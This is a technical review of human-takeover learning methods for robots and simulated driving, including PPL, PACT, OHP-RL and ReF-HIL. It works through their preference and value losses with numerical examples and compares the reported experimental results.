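PVP and AIM both turn a takeover into two fixed numbers, +1 and −1, which the person never supplied. A person who takes over to steer left shows only that they prefer steering left to letting the car hold its lane, and a preference loss uses only that comparison. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), by the same three researchers as AIM, applies such a loss directly to the policy and has no value function. PACT keeps a critic and uses the same comparison to correct it.

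### One pair of actions under two losses

The usual preference loss depends on the difference between two scores:

preference loss = −log σ( score of human action − score of replaced action )

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are a critic's values, the loss compares with PVP's label loss as follows:

| Steer left (human) | Hold lane (replaced) | Label loss | Preference loss |
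|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.60 | 2.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 8 | 162 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −3 | 8 | 0.002 |

The second and third rows have the same gap, so the preference loss is the same, while the label loss rises from 0 to 162. In the last row, the label loss would shrink the gap from 6 back to 2, but the preference loss would barely change it. DQfD's margin loss is also unaffected by the overall level of the values, but its gradient drops abruptly to zero at the margin. The preference loss's gradient shrinks gradually, and its size for each value is 0.51 in the first row, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.002 at a gap of 6.

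Without a fixed level, a reward-free critic has little to pass back to earlier states. PPL therefore spreads the signal in another way, and its scores come from the policy. Cai and colleagues took their loss from *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), a method for training machine translation models, and added a cloning term:

PPL loss = −log σ( β · log π(a_H|s) − β · log π(a_R|s) ) − log π(a_H|s)

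The first term applies to preference records and the second to the steps the person drove. With PPL's β of 0.1, suppose the policy gives the human action, steering left, a probability of 0.2 and holding the lane 0.6. The first term is then 0.75. If training swaps the two probabilities, it falls only to 0.64. At such a small β, the loss is almost linear in the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so its slope hardly changes as the human action becomes more likely.

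That can cause trouble with steering angles. Suppose the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width over angles, the person steered left by 0.6 and the agent proposed 0. The further left the curve moves, the more likely 0.6 becomes relative to 0, even after the curve's centre has passed 0.6, so the preference term is lowest at full left lock. The cloning term pulls the centre back, and if both terms apply equally in that state, the centre settles at no more than 0.63. When Cai and colleagues removed the cloning term, the car completed only 4% of its test drives.

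### Copying the preference to states the car never reached

PPL shows the person a prediction of where the agent is heading, which lets them take over before the car is in danger. But early takeovers leave a gap in the data. If the person always steers away 10 metres from the van, the data has no example of what to do at 7 metres, and a trained car that reacts slightly late will end up there. PPL fills this gap with predicted states.

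```
every 10 steps:
    the agent proposes an action; the screen shows where 10 steps of it would lead
    the person decides whether to take over for the next 10 steps
    at each of those 10 steps:
        if the person has taken over:
            carry out a_H; store (s, a_H) in the human buffer
            the agent proposes a_R; predict the next L states if it kept doing a_R
            store "a_H is better than a_R" for s and for each predicted state
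        else:
            carry out the agent's action
        train the policy on both buffers
```

Ten steps last one second in MetaDrive. If the car moves at 10 metres per second, the preview first reaches the van when the car is 10 metres away. The person steers left, and with L = 4, PPL stores the preference for steering left over holding the lane at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 metres from the van. A ten-step takeover produces 10 cloning records and 50 preference records.

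The TD loss carries a correction back to the states that led to the takeover, while PPL copies it forward to states that would have followed if nobody had taken over.

In most experiments, Cai and colleagues made the predictions by running the simulator forward. They also tried a simple formula for the car's own motion that treats all other traffic as stationary. With this formula, the success rate fell only from 81% to 78%.

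### How far ahead to copy

A larger L covers more of the states that the agent might visit, but the person's action fits those states less well. For example, a gentle turn that avoids the van from 10 metres away may not avoid it from 6 metres. In MetaDrive, success after 10,000 steps peaked at L = 4 and fell at larger values. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

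Cai and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the agent's expected return falls short of the person's:

shortfall ≤ U / (1 − γ) · ( √( [ε + 4(βM + log 2) · δ_pref] / 2β + βM²/8 ) + 2 · δ_dist )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ_dist | mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the agent visits, from 0 to 1 |
| δ_pref | mismatch between the stored action pairs and those the person and agent would really produce in each state, from 0 to 1 |
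| ε | how much higher the preference loss is for the agent than for the person |
| U | largest difference in value between two actions in one state |
| M | largest difference in log-probability between two actions in one state |

Increasing L should lower δ_dist and raise δ_pref, the same trade-off as in the experiment. The bound is very loose. The shortfall can never exceed U / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the expression in the large brackets is below 1. With β = 0.1, M = 2, ε = 0, δ_dist = 0.1 and δ_pref = 0.01, the expression is 0.68. Raising δ_pref to 0.05 makes it 1.17, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

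As the paper defines them, both mismatches are close to 1 in continuous tasks such as driving, because exact states almost never repeat and each state has a single recorded pair. The theorem therefore can't be used to choose L, which Cai and colleagues set to 4 for driving and table wiping and to 6 for a harder assembly task.

### Driving, wiping and assembling

In MetaDrive with real people, PPL reached 76% success after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for PVP. The person drove for 2,900 steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP, hence the 40% saving in human demonstrations that Cai and colleagues advertise on their project page. They also filmed one session in which a person trained the car in under 12 minutes with about 1,800 steps of demonstration (three minutes of simulated driving), noticeably fewer than in the average run.

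The other comparisons used trained policies as the expert. A simulated robot arm has to clean marks off a whiteboard in table wiping and place a metal ring over a peg in nut assembly.

| Task | PPL: expert steps / all steps | PPL success | PVP: expert steps / all steps | PVP success | Expert's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 1,200 / 6,000 | 0.80 | 2,500 / 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Table wiping | 200 / 2,000 | 0.80 | 2,300 / 4,000 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
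| Nut assembly | 48,000 / 200,000 | 0.51 | 49,000 / 200,000 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

PPL needed less than a tenth of PVP's expert steps for table wiping. In nut assembly, it succeeded more often than PVP but saved almost no expert effort.

The ablations, again in MetaDrive with a simulated expert, show why a comparison works better than copying in the predicted states:

| Version, after 10,000 steps | Success |
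|---|---|
| Full PPL | 0.81 |
| Cloning the human action in real states only | 0.42 |
| Cloning the human action in the predicted states | 0.36 |
| Preferences with a random action as the rejected one | 0.38 |
| Preferences with a random action as the favoured one | 0.45 |
| Two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC-HF | 0.35 and 0.32 |

Cloning the person's action in the predicted states didn't help, presumably because the action was often wrong for those states. A preference only requires that the person's action be better than the one the agent was about to take, which it could still be. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because IPO and SLiC-HF, in the last row, learned from the same kind of comparisons and did worse than plain cloning. The exact form of the loss therefore matters a great deal, though the paper doesn't explain why.

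### Does PPL make TD learning unnecessary?

PPL has no critic and beats PVP, so an agent can learn to drive from takeovers without TD learning. Removing the TD loss greatly hurt performance in PVP's ablation, but this doesn't contradict PPL's result, because PVP's actor learns only from the critic, while PPL's policy learns directly from the human actions.

The results are weaker evidence about which way of spreading a correction is better. All methods with a simulated expert used the same takeover rule, which is fair but happens to suit PPL. In MetaDrive, the expert took over when the predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow. Many of PVP's labels were therefore on states that were still safe, and the TD loss could only spread them to even earlier states.

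In the AIM experiments, where the expert stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the agent's, PVP reached 62% after 2,000 steps. Here it reached 56% after 10,000. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but PVP probably performs worse when takeovers come early. Training PVP's critic on PPL's predicted states or adding a critic to PPL would be a good test, but Cai and colleagues did neither.

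PPL also can't learn from what happened before a takeover, because it ignores the agent's own steps. Suppose the agent enters a blocked lane five seconds before the blockage appears in the one-second preview. PPL can teach it to swerve at the last moment. A TD loss could in principle also teach it to avoid the lane, but this is unreliable because PVP tends to assign positive values to rescues.

### When the predicted states are wrong

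With the simple motion formula, the predicted car drives straight through obstacles. If L were 20 in the van example, the last records would place the car 10 metres past the back of the van and still mark steering left as the preferred action. The formula also assumes that other traffic stands still, so it can't predict that a car is about to cut in.

Cai and colleagues added random noise to PPL's predictions. PPL still outperformed the other methods with noise of up to 25% of the state's size in driving and wiping, and up to 12.5% in nut assembly. However, random errors tend to cancel out over many records, while a formula that never predicts cutting in makes the same error every time.

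Camera images are a further obstacle. The driving agent's state is a list of 259 numbers, and a simulator can easily compute its future values. A robot that learns from raw images, as PVP4Real's delivery robot did, would need a model that predicts future images.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does not use predicted states. Its method, PHIL, uses a real robot arm whose policy plans 30 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of movement. A headset displays the planned path in the room. During a takeover, the policy keeps planning, and PHIL compares each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot actually carried out from the same position.

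They trained policies with five episodes of corrections per task. Some operators' corrections were proactive, made with the preview, and others were reactive, made without it. The table averages the success rates over four tasks, with 25 trials each:

| Corrections | Cloning (HG-DAgger) | Preference loss (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 37% | 31% |
| Proactive | 40% | 54% |
| Two proactive and three reactive episodes | 52% | 12% |

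The preference loss did best with purely proactive corrections and collapsed when proactive and reactive corrections were mixed, while cloning benefited from the mixture. The paper doesn't explain the collapse. One possible reason is that reactive corrections include backing out of a mistake, which a proactive correction in a similar position would mark as the wrong move. Whatever the cause, the problem could also affect PPL, since a person watching a preview will still sometimes react late.

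### How PACT corrects the critic

PACT, by Liu and colleagues, builds on HIL-SERL and keeps its reward for completing the task. It reduces the undeserved credit that mistakes get from a later rescue. PPL avoids this problem by having no critic.

PACT first looks for the bad steps. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, PACT marks the start of a bad segment, which lasts until progress recovers or the person takes over.

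Next, PACT checks how the critic ranks the two actions at the takeover, in state s_h:

A = max( Q⁻(s_h, policy's action) − Q⁻(s_h, human action), 0 )

A is positive only if the critic rates the policy's action above the person's. PACT then lowers the TD target for each step in the bad segment:

corrected target = r + γ · Q⁻(s′, a′) − ω · A

The weight ω grows from 0.05 at the start of the segment to 1 at the end, because the last steps are more likely to have caused the takeover.

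Suppose an arm drifts away from a slot for five steps before a person takes over. The critic values the policy's action at 0.7 and the person's at 0.5, so A is 0.2. The last column below also includes the cuts that the TD loss passes back from later steps, using PACT's γ of 0.98 and assuming that the actor would still make the same moves.

| Step | ω | Direct cut | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
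| 2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The direct cuts get larger towards the takeover, as intended, but the total cuts get smaller. Until the actor changes its behaviour, the first step loses the most value, even though PACT was supposed to reduce that step's value the least.

The actor also learns from the comparison through a loss of its own:

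actor preference loss = ‖ā − a_H‖² + 1 / ( ‖ā − a_R‖² + small constant )

Here ā is the actor's average action. The first term pulls ā towards the human action, and the second pushes it away from the policy's action at the takeover. Liu and colleagues chose distances over log-probabilities because the gradient of a log-probability loss can grow without limit as the actor's action distribution narrows.

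### PACT's results and its blind spot

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm:

| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success | HIL-SERL takeover rate | PACT takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Pick and place an eggplant | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
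| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Average | 58% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Average training time also fell, from 81 to 63 minutes. The peg task accounts for over 40% of the improvement in success, but PACT was ahead on every task. On block insertion, after 30 minutes of training, full PACT succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the actor's preference loss. Correcting the values therefore seems to matter more than pulling the actor towards the person's actions.

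However, the correction has no effect once the critic ranks the human action first, because A is then zero and the bad steps again receive full credit for the rescue. A correct ranking at the takeover doesn't remove this credit, which comes from the high value of the rescue itself.

In the bad segments, PACT's values were 0.04 to 0.15 below the recorded return, while HIL-SERL's were too high. Accumulating cuts could explain PACT's underestimation. Noise in the critic could too, because A includes only errors that favour the policy. Some underestimation is desirable here because the recorded return includes the person's help.

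PACT also depends on its progress estimates, which Liu and colleagues say may fail on repetitive movements. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) gets a similar signal from the takeover alone, by assuming that each step before it was worse than the last. With 876 corrections from 120 people, a value function trained on neighbouring steps helped predict the time until the next correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.14 seconds when all pairs of earlier steps were used. So a takeover seems to be better evidence of a recent decline than of a ranking of all the earlier steps. Nobody has yet used these values to train a robot.

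### When the critic and the person disagree

PACT assumes that the critic is wrong when it assigns a higher value to the policy's action than to the human's. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the opposite choice. Its actor also moves towards the human action and away from the replaced one, but the strength of this preference depends on the critic. The target strength is σ(value of human action − value of current policy's action), so the preference weakens as the policy's action gains value relative to the human action. If the human action has a value of 0.5 and the policy's action 0.7, the strength is 0.45, compared with 0.55 if the values are reversed.

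OHP-RL's approach lets the robot become better than a mediocre teacher, but only if the critic has learned enough from the reward to be reliable. PACT's approach is safer early in training, when the critic has learned little, but worse when the person is wrong, which *Q-OIL* found to be common.

OHP-RL needed the reward to work reliably. On a bell-pressing task, it succeeded every time with the reward, but only 34% of the time when the actor learned from preferences alone. Mo and colleagues also compared it with a version of PVP that they had adapted to use rewards and to put a label of 0.1 on only the first step of each takeover. Both methods pressed the bell every time, but OHP-RL did much better at pushing a ball (70% against 32%) and moving a sandbag (68% against 34%). These results favour preferences over value labels, although the heavily modified PVP may not represent the original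 well.

They then made the corrections less helpful by having the operator only move the arm out of danger, not towards the goal. On the sandbag task, OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a method that partly imitates the human actions fell from 66% to 30%.

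## Anchoring values to successful human runs in ReF-HIL

PACT and OHP-RL both compare the human action with the policy's action, but a critic can rank the two correctly while its values for both are badly wrong. Suppose steering left 15 metres from the van has a true value of 0.9 and holding the lane has a true value of 0. A critic that outputs 0.2 and 0.1 ranks them correctly, so a ranking loss with a small margin is zero and doesn't correct the values. If the agent then tries a clumsy late swerve that earns 0.4, the critic learns to value the swerve at 0.4, and the actor switches to it from the better action, which the critic still values at 0.2.

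In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found this problem in a pick-and-place policy trained with Conservative Q-Learning, which deliberately keeps values low. The policy got worse when live training began and recovered only as the values rose to a realistic level.

ReF-HIL, which Luo, Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the value of successful human behaviour and discourages critic values below that estimate. It keeps a task reward and builds on two other robot methods, HIL-SERL and Max-Q, whose critics make opposite errors.

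### HIL-SERL and slow credit

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL. A person first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure, which are used to train a classifier that gives a positive reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The person then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and takes over with a 3D mouse during live training.

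HIL-SERL stores demonstrations in one buffer and live steps in another, and samples equally from both for each batch. Human steps from takeovers go into both buffers, so they are sampled often in training. HIL-SERL uses no value labels or ranking loss. A human action gains value only when the TD loss propagates the reward back to it.

In the original experiments, a robot trained with this simple recipe succeeded in all 100 trials on each of a dozen tasks, including inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies that only imitated people had an average success rate of 49.7%. Live corrections were essential on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the car dashboard task.

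The reward can take a long time to reach earlier steps, though, because the TD target uses the action the current policy would take next. Suppose a person drives the whole way past the van, and the critic learns that steering left at 15 metres is worth 1. If the actor would still hold its lane there, and the critic values that at 0.1, the target for the person's previous step is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 instead of 0.9. The critic can therefore give a successful human run almost no value until the actor learns to finish it.

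HIL-SERL's values can also be too high. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the values and can make training unstable. This resembles the leak in the three-state example.

### Max-Q and the rescued mistake

Max-Q, Wang and Wang's method, gives human runs credit sooner. Its critic learns from recorded returns, so a successful run gets its full value as soon as it enters the buffer. On a simulated peg-insertion task, Max-Q reached 99% success after about 4,400 training steps, while HIL-SERL reached 100% after 100,000. The published times slightly understate Max-Q's training time relative to HIL-SERL's, because only Max-Q's is measured from the first saved checkpoint.

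The drawback is that rescues give undeserved credit to earlier mistakes. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, provides some independent evidence that mixed data is a problem for such critics. The evidence comes from a single recorded attempt at wiping a whiteboard, which included a failure and a recovery. A critic fitted to recorded returns gave noisy values that separated the good and bad stretches poorly.

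*ROVE* handles rescues by placing a penalty of −500 at the point where the person starts to make real progress. The penalty lowers the return of every earlier step in that attempt, so the mistake no longer looks good, but neither do the harmless steps before it. To limit this side effect, the critic's loss gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data.

### A reference critic trained on human success

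ReF-HIL trains a second critic, the reference critic, separately from the online critic that guides the robot. The reference critic learns mainly from human success, and the training program treats each kind of experience differently:

| Experience | What it trains |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, and the human steps of takeovers that end in success | reference critic, reference policy, value floor, action region |
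| Brief corrections, after which the robot continues | action region |
| Up to ten robot steps before a takeover | ranking loss |
| Whole attempts that end in a state the person marks as unrecoverable | reference critic; the marked state also gets a fixed low value |
| Every step the robot carries out | replay data for the online critic |

Only the human part of a rescue therefore goes into the pool of successes, so the reference critic doesn't credit the robot's mistake with the person's success.

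The reference critic uses a method from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), a form of TD learning that uses only actions in the data. For each state, it estimates an average of the recorded actions' values, weighted towards the higher ones. If two equally common actions have values of 0.4 and 0.8, their ordinary average is 0.6. Weighting errors above the estimate nine times as heavily as errors below it gives 0.76. An untried action can't raise this estimate, even if the network gives it a high value.

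The method then trains a reference policy to clone the successful human steps, giving more weight to the better ones. The policy provides a reference action in every state, including those where no person acted.

The online critic's TD target also uses the reference action. As in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the target uses the value of the robot's next action or of the reference action, whichever is higher. In the van example, if the reference policy steers left at 15 metres, the target for the previous step becomes 0.9 even while the actor still holds its lane. The two critics do this for a range of time horizons, so each outputs a list of values. The examples below use a single value for simplicity.

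### A floor without a ceiling

The reference critic affects the online critic through a one-sided penalty:

floor loss = max(0, reference value − online value)²

Both values are for the reference action, and the penalty applies in states from successful human runs. Suppose the reference value is 0.7. If the online critic outputs 0.4, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and training raises the output. If it outputs 0.9, the loss is zero. A fixed label of 0.7 would pull the 0.9 down, even if the robot had found a quicker way to finish than the person's.

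The value can fall below the floor because the TD loss applies to the same output. With equal weights on the two losses, a TD target of 0.4 and a floor of 0.7 produce a value of 0.55, midway between them, just as PVP's value settles midway between its label and TD target. With a TD target of 0.9, the value settles at 0.9.

In *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), Oh, Guo and colleagues used the same one-sided squared loss to help game-playing agents repeat their own best attempts. They argued that in an environment without randomness, an achieved return can't exceed the best possible return, so it is a safe lower bound. *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead applies a lower bound in the target itself, using the larger of the TD target and the recorded return.

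This argument doesn't fully cover ReF-HIL. Its floor is a network's estimate for an action that perhaps nobody took, and the estimate comes mostly from successes. Suppose a plug slips out of the gripper half the time, however well the person holds it. If only the successful attempts enter the data, the floor could be about twice as high as it should be. Failures correct this overestimate only when the person marks them as unrecoverable.

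### Lowering mistakes without lowering the path

The online critic splits each value into two parts:

Q(s,a) = value of the reference action + advantage of a over the reference action

The floor acts on the first part and the ranking loss on the second. For up to ten robot steps before a takeover, or one second of movement, the ranking loss is:

ranking loss = max(0, c + advantage of the robot's action)

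The reward subtracts a small penalty c at every step. Suppose c is 0.05, the reference action has a value of 0.7 and the robot's mistake has a value of 0.8. The advantage is then 0.1 and the loss is 0.15. Training lowers the advantage to −0.05, which brings the mistake's value down to 0.65. The reference action stays at 0.7, so correcting the mistake doesn't lower the value of the successful path.

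EIL also labels a fixed number of steps before a takeover, which risks penalizing harmless ones. ReF-HIL has some protection against this because the advantage is zero by definition when the robot's action is identical to the reference policy's, so the ranking loss can't change it. The protection is weaker when the two actions differ slightly, because training still pushes for a gap of 0.05 between them.

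The ranking loss doesn't help when no action can succeed. If a cable has fallen out of reach, the critic could value the reference action at 0.7 and every other action lower, and the ranking loss would be zero. So when the person marks a state as unrecoverable, both critics learn a fixed value for it, equal to the discounted sum of step penalties if the robot never succeeds. With c = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps left, that is about −0.63. The TD loss then carries this low value back to the steps that led there.

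### A region around human actions

ReF-HIL's critic, like PVP's, could overrate actions that nobody has tried. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) describe this in *From Action Labels to Sets* as a general weakness of pairwise comparisons, which order two actions and leave the rest of the action space largely unconstrained. Their method turns each correction into a set of acceptable actions and narrows the set as more corrections arrive.

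ReF-HIL instead trains a network to score how close an action is to recorded human actions. The score is highest near those actions and falls off in a bell curve around them. Luo, Wang and colleagues call the allowed region the Human Action Fence. It contains every action that scores at least 90% as high as the reference action.

The robot can deviate further from the reference action where people are less consistent. If people always took the reference action, a bell curve with a width of 0.2 would allow deviations of only about 0.09, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. If people's actions varied around the reference action with a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit would grow to about 0.17.

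Inside the region, the critic's learned values apply. Outside it, the value is:

Q(s,a) = value of the reference action − c − squared distance from the reference action

Suppose the reference policy steers left by 0.6, an action with a value of 0.7, and c is 0.05. Holding the lane, at a steering angle of 0, then has a value of 0.7 − 0.05 − 0.36 = 0.29, while steering left by 0.3 has a value of 0.56. The actor therefore moves towards the reference action until it enters the region, then follows the learned values.

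Earlier methods for learning from recordings defined similar regions. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) penalises actions that are rare in the data, which still favours common actions over better ones within the region. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the penalty inside the region and applies a fixed one outside it, whereas ReF-HIL's penalty grows with distance.

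The region always includes the reference action, which is a problem if that action is bad. Suppose people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A reference policy that outputs a single action could average the two and head straight for the obstacle. The floor would then keep that action's value too high until the TD loss or a marked failure lowered it.

### Five tasks on one robot arm

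Luo, Wang and colleagues tested ReF-HIL on a single robot arm with three cameras, starting from 20 demonstrations per task. They compared it with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents SiLRI, which combines a task reward with cloning of human actions. SiLRI keeps the policy close to those actions where they are consistent and lets it deviate more where they vary.

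The table gives success rates over 60 trials without human help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route a cable with two branches | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

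ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task and excluding pretraining. The results in the last two rows are the most impressive, because the robot has to complete several stages before it gets any reward for success. A value floor should help most on such tasks, since the TD loss has to propagate the reward back through the most steps.

Each success rate comes from three batches of 20 trials, and the published error margins describe the spread between batches, not how much the result would change if the team trained the robot again. The plug result of 91.7% ± 2.9, for example, shows that the final policy performed consistently, but a second training run could have produced a much better or worse policy.

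### What the floor and the region contribute

Luo, Wang and colleagues checked the values directly against one successful cable-routing run from late in training, which the robot finished in 57 steps, four fewer than the fastest demonstration. They compared the return at each step with the values from critics saved earlier. After about five minutes of training, ReF-HIL's critic was off by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.648 for a version without value shaping. That version's values were reasonable near the end of the task but far too low in the early steps. ReF-HIL overestimated parts of the run at first, but the overestimates faded with more training.

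After five minutes, the robot probably couldn't route the cable, so a low value was a fair prediction of what it would achieve at that point. Some of the 0.648 therefore isn't error. The comparison shows that the floor makes the critic's early values reflect what is possible, which is more useful for learning. It doesn't show whether the floor also inflates the values of failed runs, because the team checked only a successful one.

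Removing value shaping lowered success on all five tasks, including a drop from 95.0% to 46.7% on cable routing. This is good evidence that the module helps, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes, because the module combines the floor, the ranking loss and the labels for unrecoverable states. The version without value shaping also kept the reference policy and used its actions in the TD target, so the full benefit of learning from successful human runs may be larger than these drops suggest.

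The action region has a less consistent effect. Removing it lowered success on cable routing by 18.3 percentage points but raised success on gear fitting from 95% to 100%, a difference of only three trials out of 60. Gear-fitting attempts also took about half as long without the region (20 steps on average instead of 40, counting each failure as a full-length attempt), which is a clearer sign that the region hurt performance on that task. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that this can happen when a task needs only small adjustments and the human corrections are inconsistent.

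They also tested whether the robot should keep imitating inside the region. With a cloning penalty there, success on cable routing was 45% after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without it. The reference policy alone reached 65%. These are single runs, but Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they gave SiLRI's cloning term a constant weight. The robot learned quickly at first, then got worse as more imperfect corrections came in.

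### Why HIL-SERL scored so low

HIL-SERL's average in the ReF-HIL comparison was 5%, while its inventors reported 100% on every task. Other teams have also run it:

| Team | Tasks | Training time | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | a dozen assembly and handling tasks | mostly 1–2.5 hours | 100% |
| Wang and Wang | USB plug | about 5 hours | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | five arm tasks | 81 minutes on average | 58% |
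| Zhao and colleagues | four arm tasks | matched to SiLRI | 42% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | five arm tasks | matched to ReF-HIL | 5% |

*HiFun* (2026), which presents a method for robot hands, reports another low score for HIL-SERL, an average of 46% on four tasks even with a ready-made hand skill. HiFun reached 100% with the same training budget.

Training time probably explains much of the difference. HIL-SERL needed 2.5 hours to learn to pick up and insert a USB plug in its inventors' experiments and about five hours in Wang and Wang's, whereas ReF-HIL reached 90% on its plug task in about 41 minutes. The size of the workspace matters too, because a robot that explores a larger space needs longer to find the reward. Zhao and colleagues moved objects by up to 30 centimetres and left the arm free to rotate, and they say earlier studies moved objects by less than 10 centimetres.

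Another possible cause is the baselines' code, which Luo, Wang and colleagues adapted from the public versions to their own robot. A poor setting could have lowered the scores. Results on the block-pushing task, which both teams used, are mixed. SiLRI fell from 67% in its inventors' tests to 55% here, and HIL-SERL from 27% to 17%, which are modest drops given that the earlier tests had only 15 trials. HG-DAgger rose from 53% to 87%. Zhao and colleagues found that its results on this task depended heavily on the operator's skill, so a better operator may explain the rise.

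ReF-HIL's operator also marked unrecoverable states, which gave it information that the other methods didn't use. The team criticises how Max-Q and PACT handle rescues but didn't compare ReF-HIL with either. So far, ReF-HIL has learned hard tasks in about an hour in one laboratory, and HIL-SERL has learned similar ones in a few hours elsewhere. Training HIL-SERL for five hours on the same plug task would show whether ReF-HIL ends up performing better or only learns faster.

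## How good people's corrections are, and the response of Q-OIL

ReF-HIL learns its values from runs that people finished successfully, but most of the other methods assume that the human action is good at every step of a takeover. *Q-OIL* tested this assumption by recording real takeovers and scoring each action with a trained critic. For some participants, the human action scored higher than the robot's only slightly more than half the time. The paper then introduces a method, also called Q-OIL, that uses human actions as suggestions for what to try and relies on the task's reward to determine which actions are good.

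### Eight people and a reference critic

Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The tasks came from Robomimic, a set of pick-and-place and assembly problems. Participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. Their 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and they controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

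To score the actions, the team trained a separate policy and critic on each task, using a reward for success. When success is the only reward, a value is easy to convert into time. With γ = 0.99, a state 20 steps from the goal has a value of 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, and a state 63 steps away has a value of 0.53. The team used this conversion to define a score for each action:

suboptimality = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

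The best action scores 1. If the goal is 20 steps away and an action scores 3.16, the robot will need about 63 steps after taking it.

The team also scored each whole takeover by the number of steps closer to the goal it brought the robot, divided by the takeover's length. For example, a 20-step takeover that raises the value from 0.60 to 0.70 brings the robot from 51 steps away from the goal to 35.5, so it scores about 0.77. A takeover at the reference policy's pace scores 1, and one that leaves the robot farther from the goal scores below 0.

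| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean suboptimality of takeover actions | 3.16 |
| Mean suboptimality of human demonstrations | 1.91 |
| Takeovers slower than the reference policy | 83.0% |
| Takeovers that lost ground | 30.1% |
| Corrections in which the human action beat the robot's | 51.8–69.9% |

People were noticeably worse at correcting the robot than at demonstrating the task from the start. This makes sense because a demonstrator chooses the approach, while someone who takes over has to continue from whatever awkward position the robot has reached.

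### What the reference critic can get wrong

These scores depend on the critic's accuracy, and small errors matter most near the goal. Suppose the critic gives the best action a value of 0.95 and the human action 0.90. These values correspond to about 5 and 10.5 steps, so the human action scores 2.05. If the human action was actually just as good and the critic undervalued it by 0.05, the score makes a perfect action look about twice as slow as it is.

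The critic may also underrate strategies that are rare in its training data. For example, if an object can be grasped from the left or the right, a critic trained on a policy that grasps from the right has little basis for judging grasps from the left. The team found a related pattern in its own data. By the end of training, the robots chose different actions from the ones people had shown them, and the critic scored the robots' actions at least as high. The team attributes this to people and robots settling on different solutions, since both succeeded about 70–80% of the time.

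The 3.16 figure is rough, but a study that used no learned critic also found that help can be useless or harmful. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could redirect the robot once per tunnel, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered.

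Experienced and intermediate operators improved on the robot's own exploration. Novices made no significant difference overall, and some made the exploration worse. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices were also as confident in their decisions as experienced operators (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), so asking people how sure they are wouldn't be a good way to filter out bad corrections.

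### When people step in

RLIF's simulated person takes over when their own action would be clearly better than the robot's. In the Q-OIL study, however, the robot's action was about as close to the best one just before people took over as at other times. The clearer difference was in recent progress, which had usually stalled or reversed before a takeover. This held for all eight participants.

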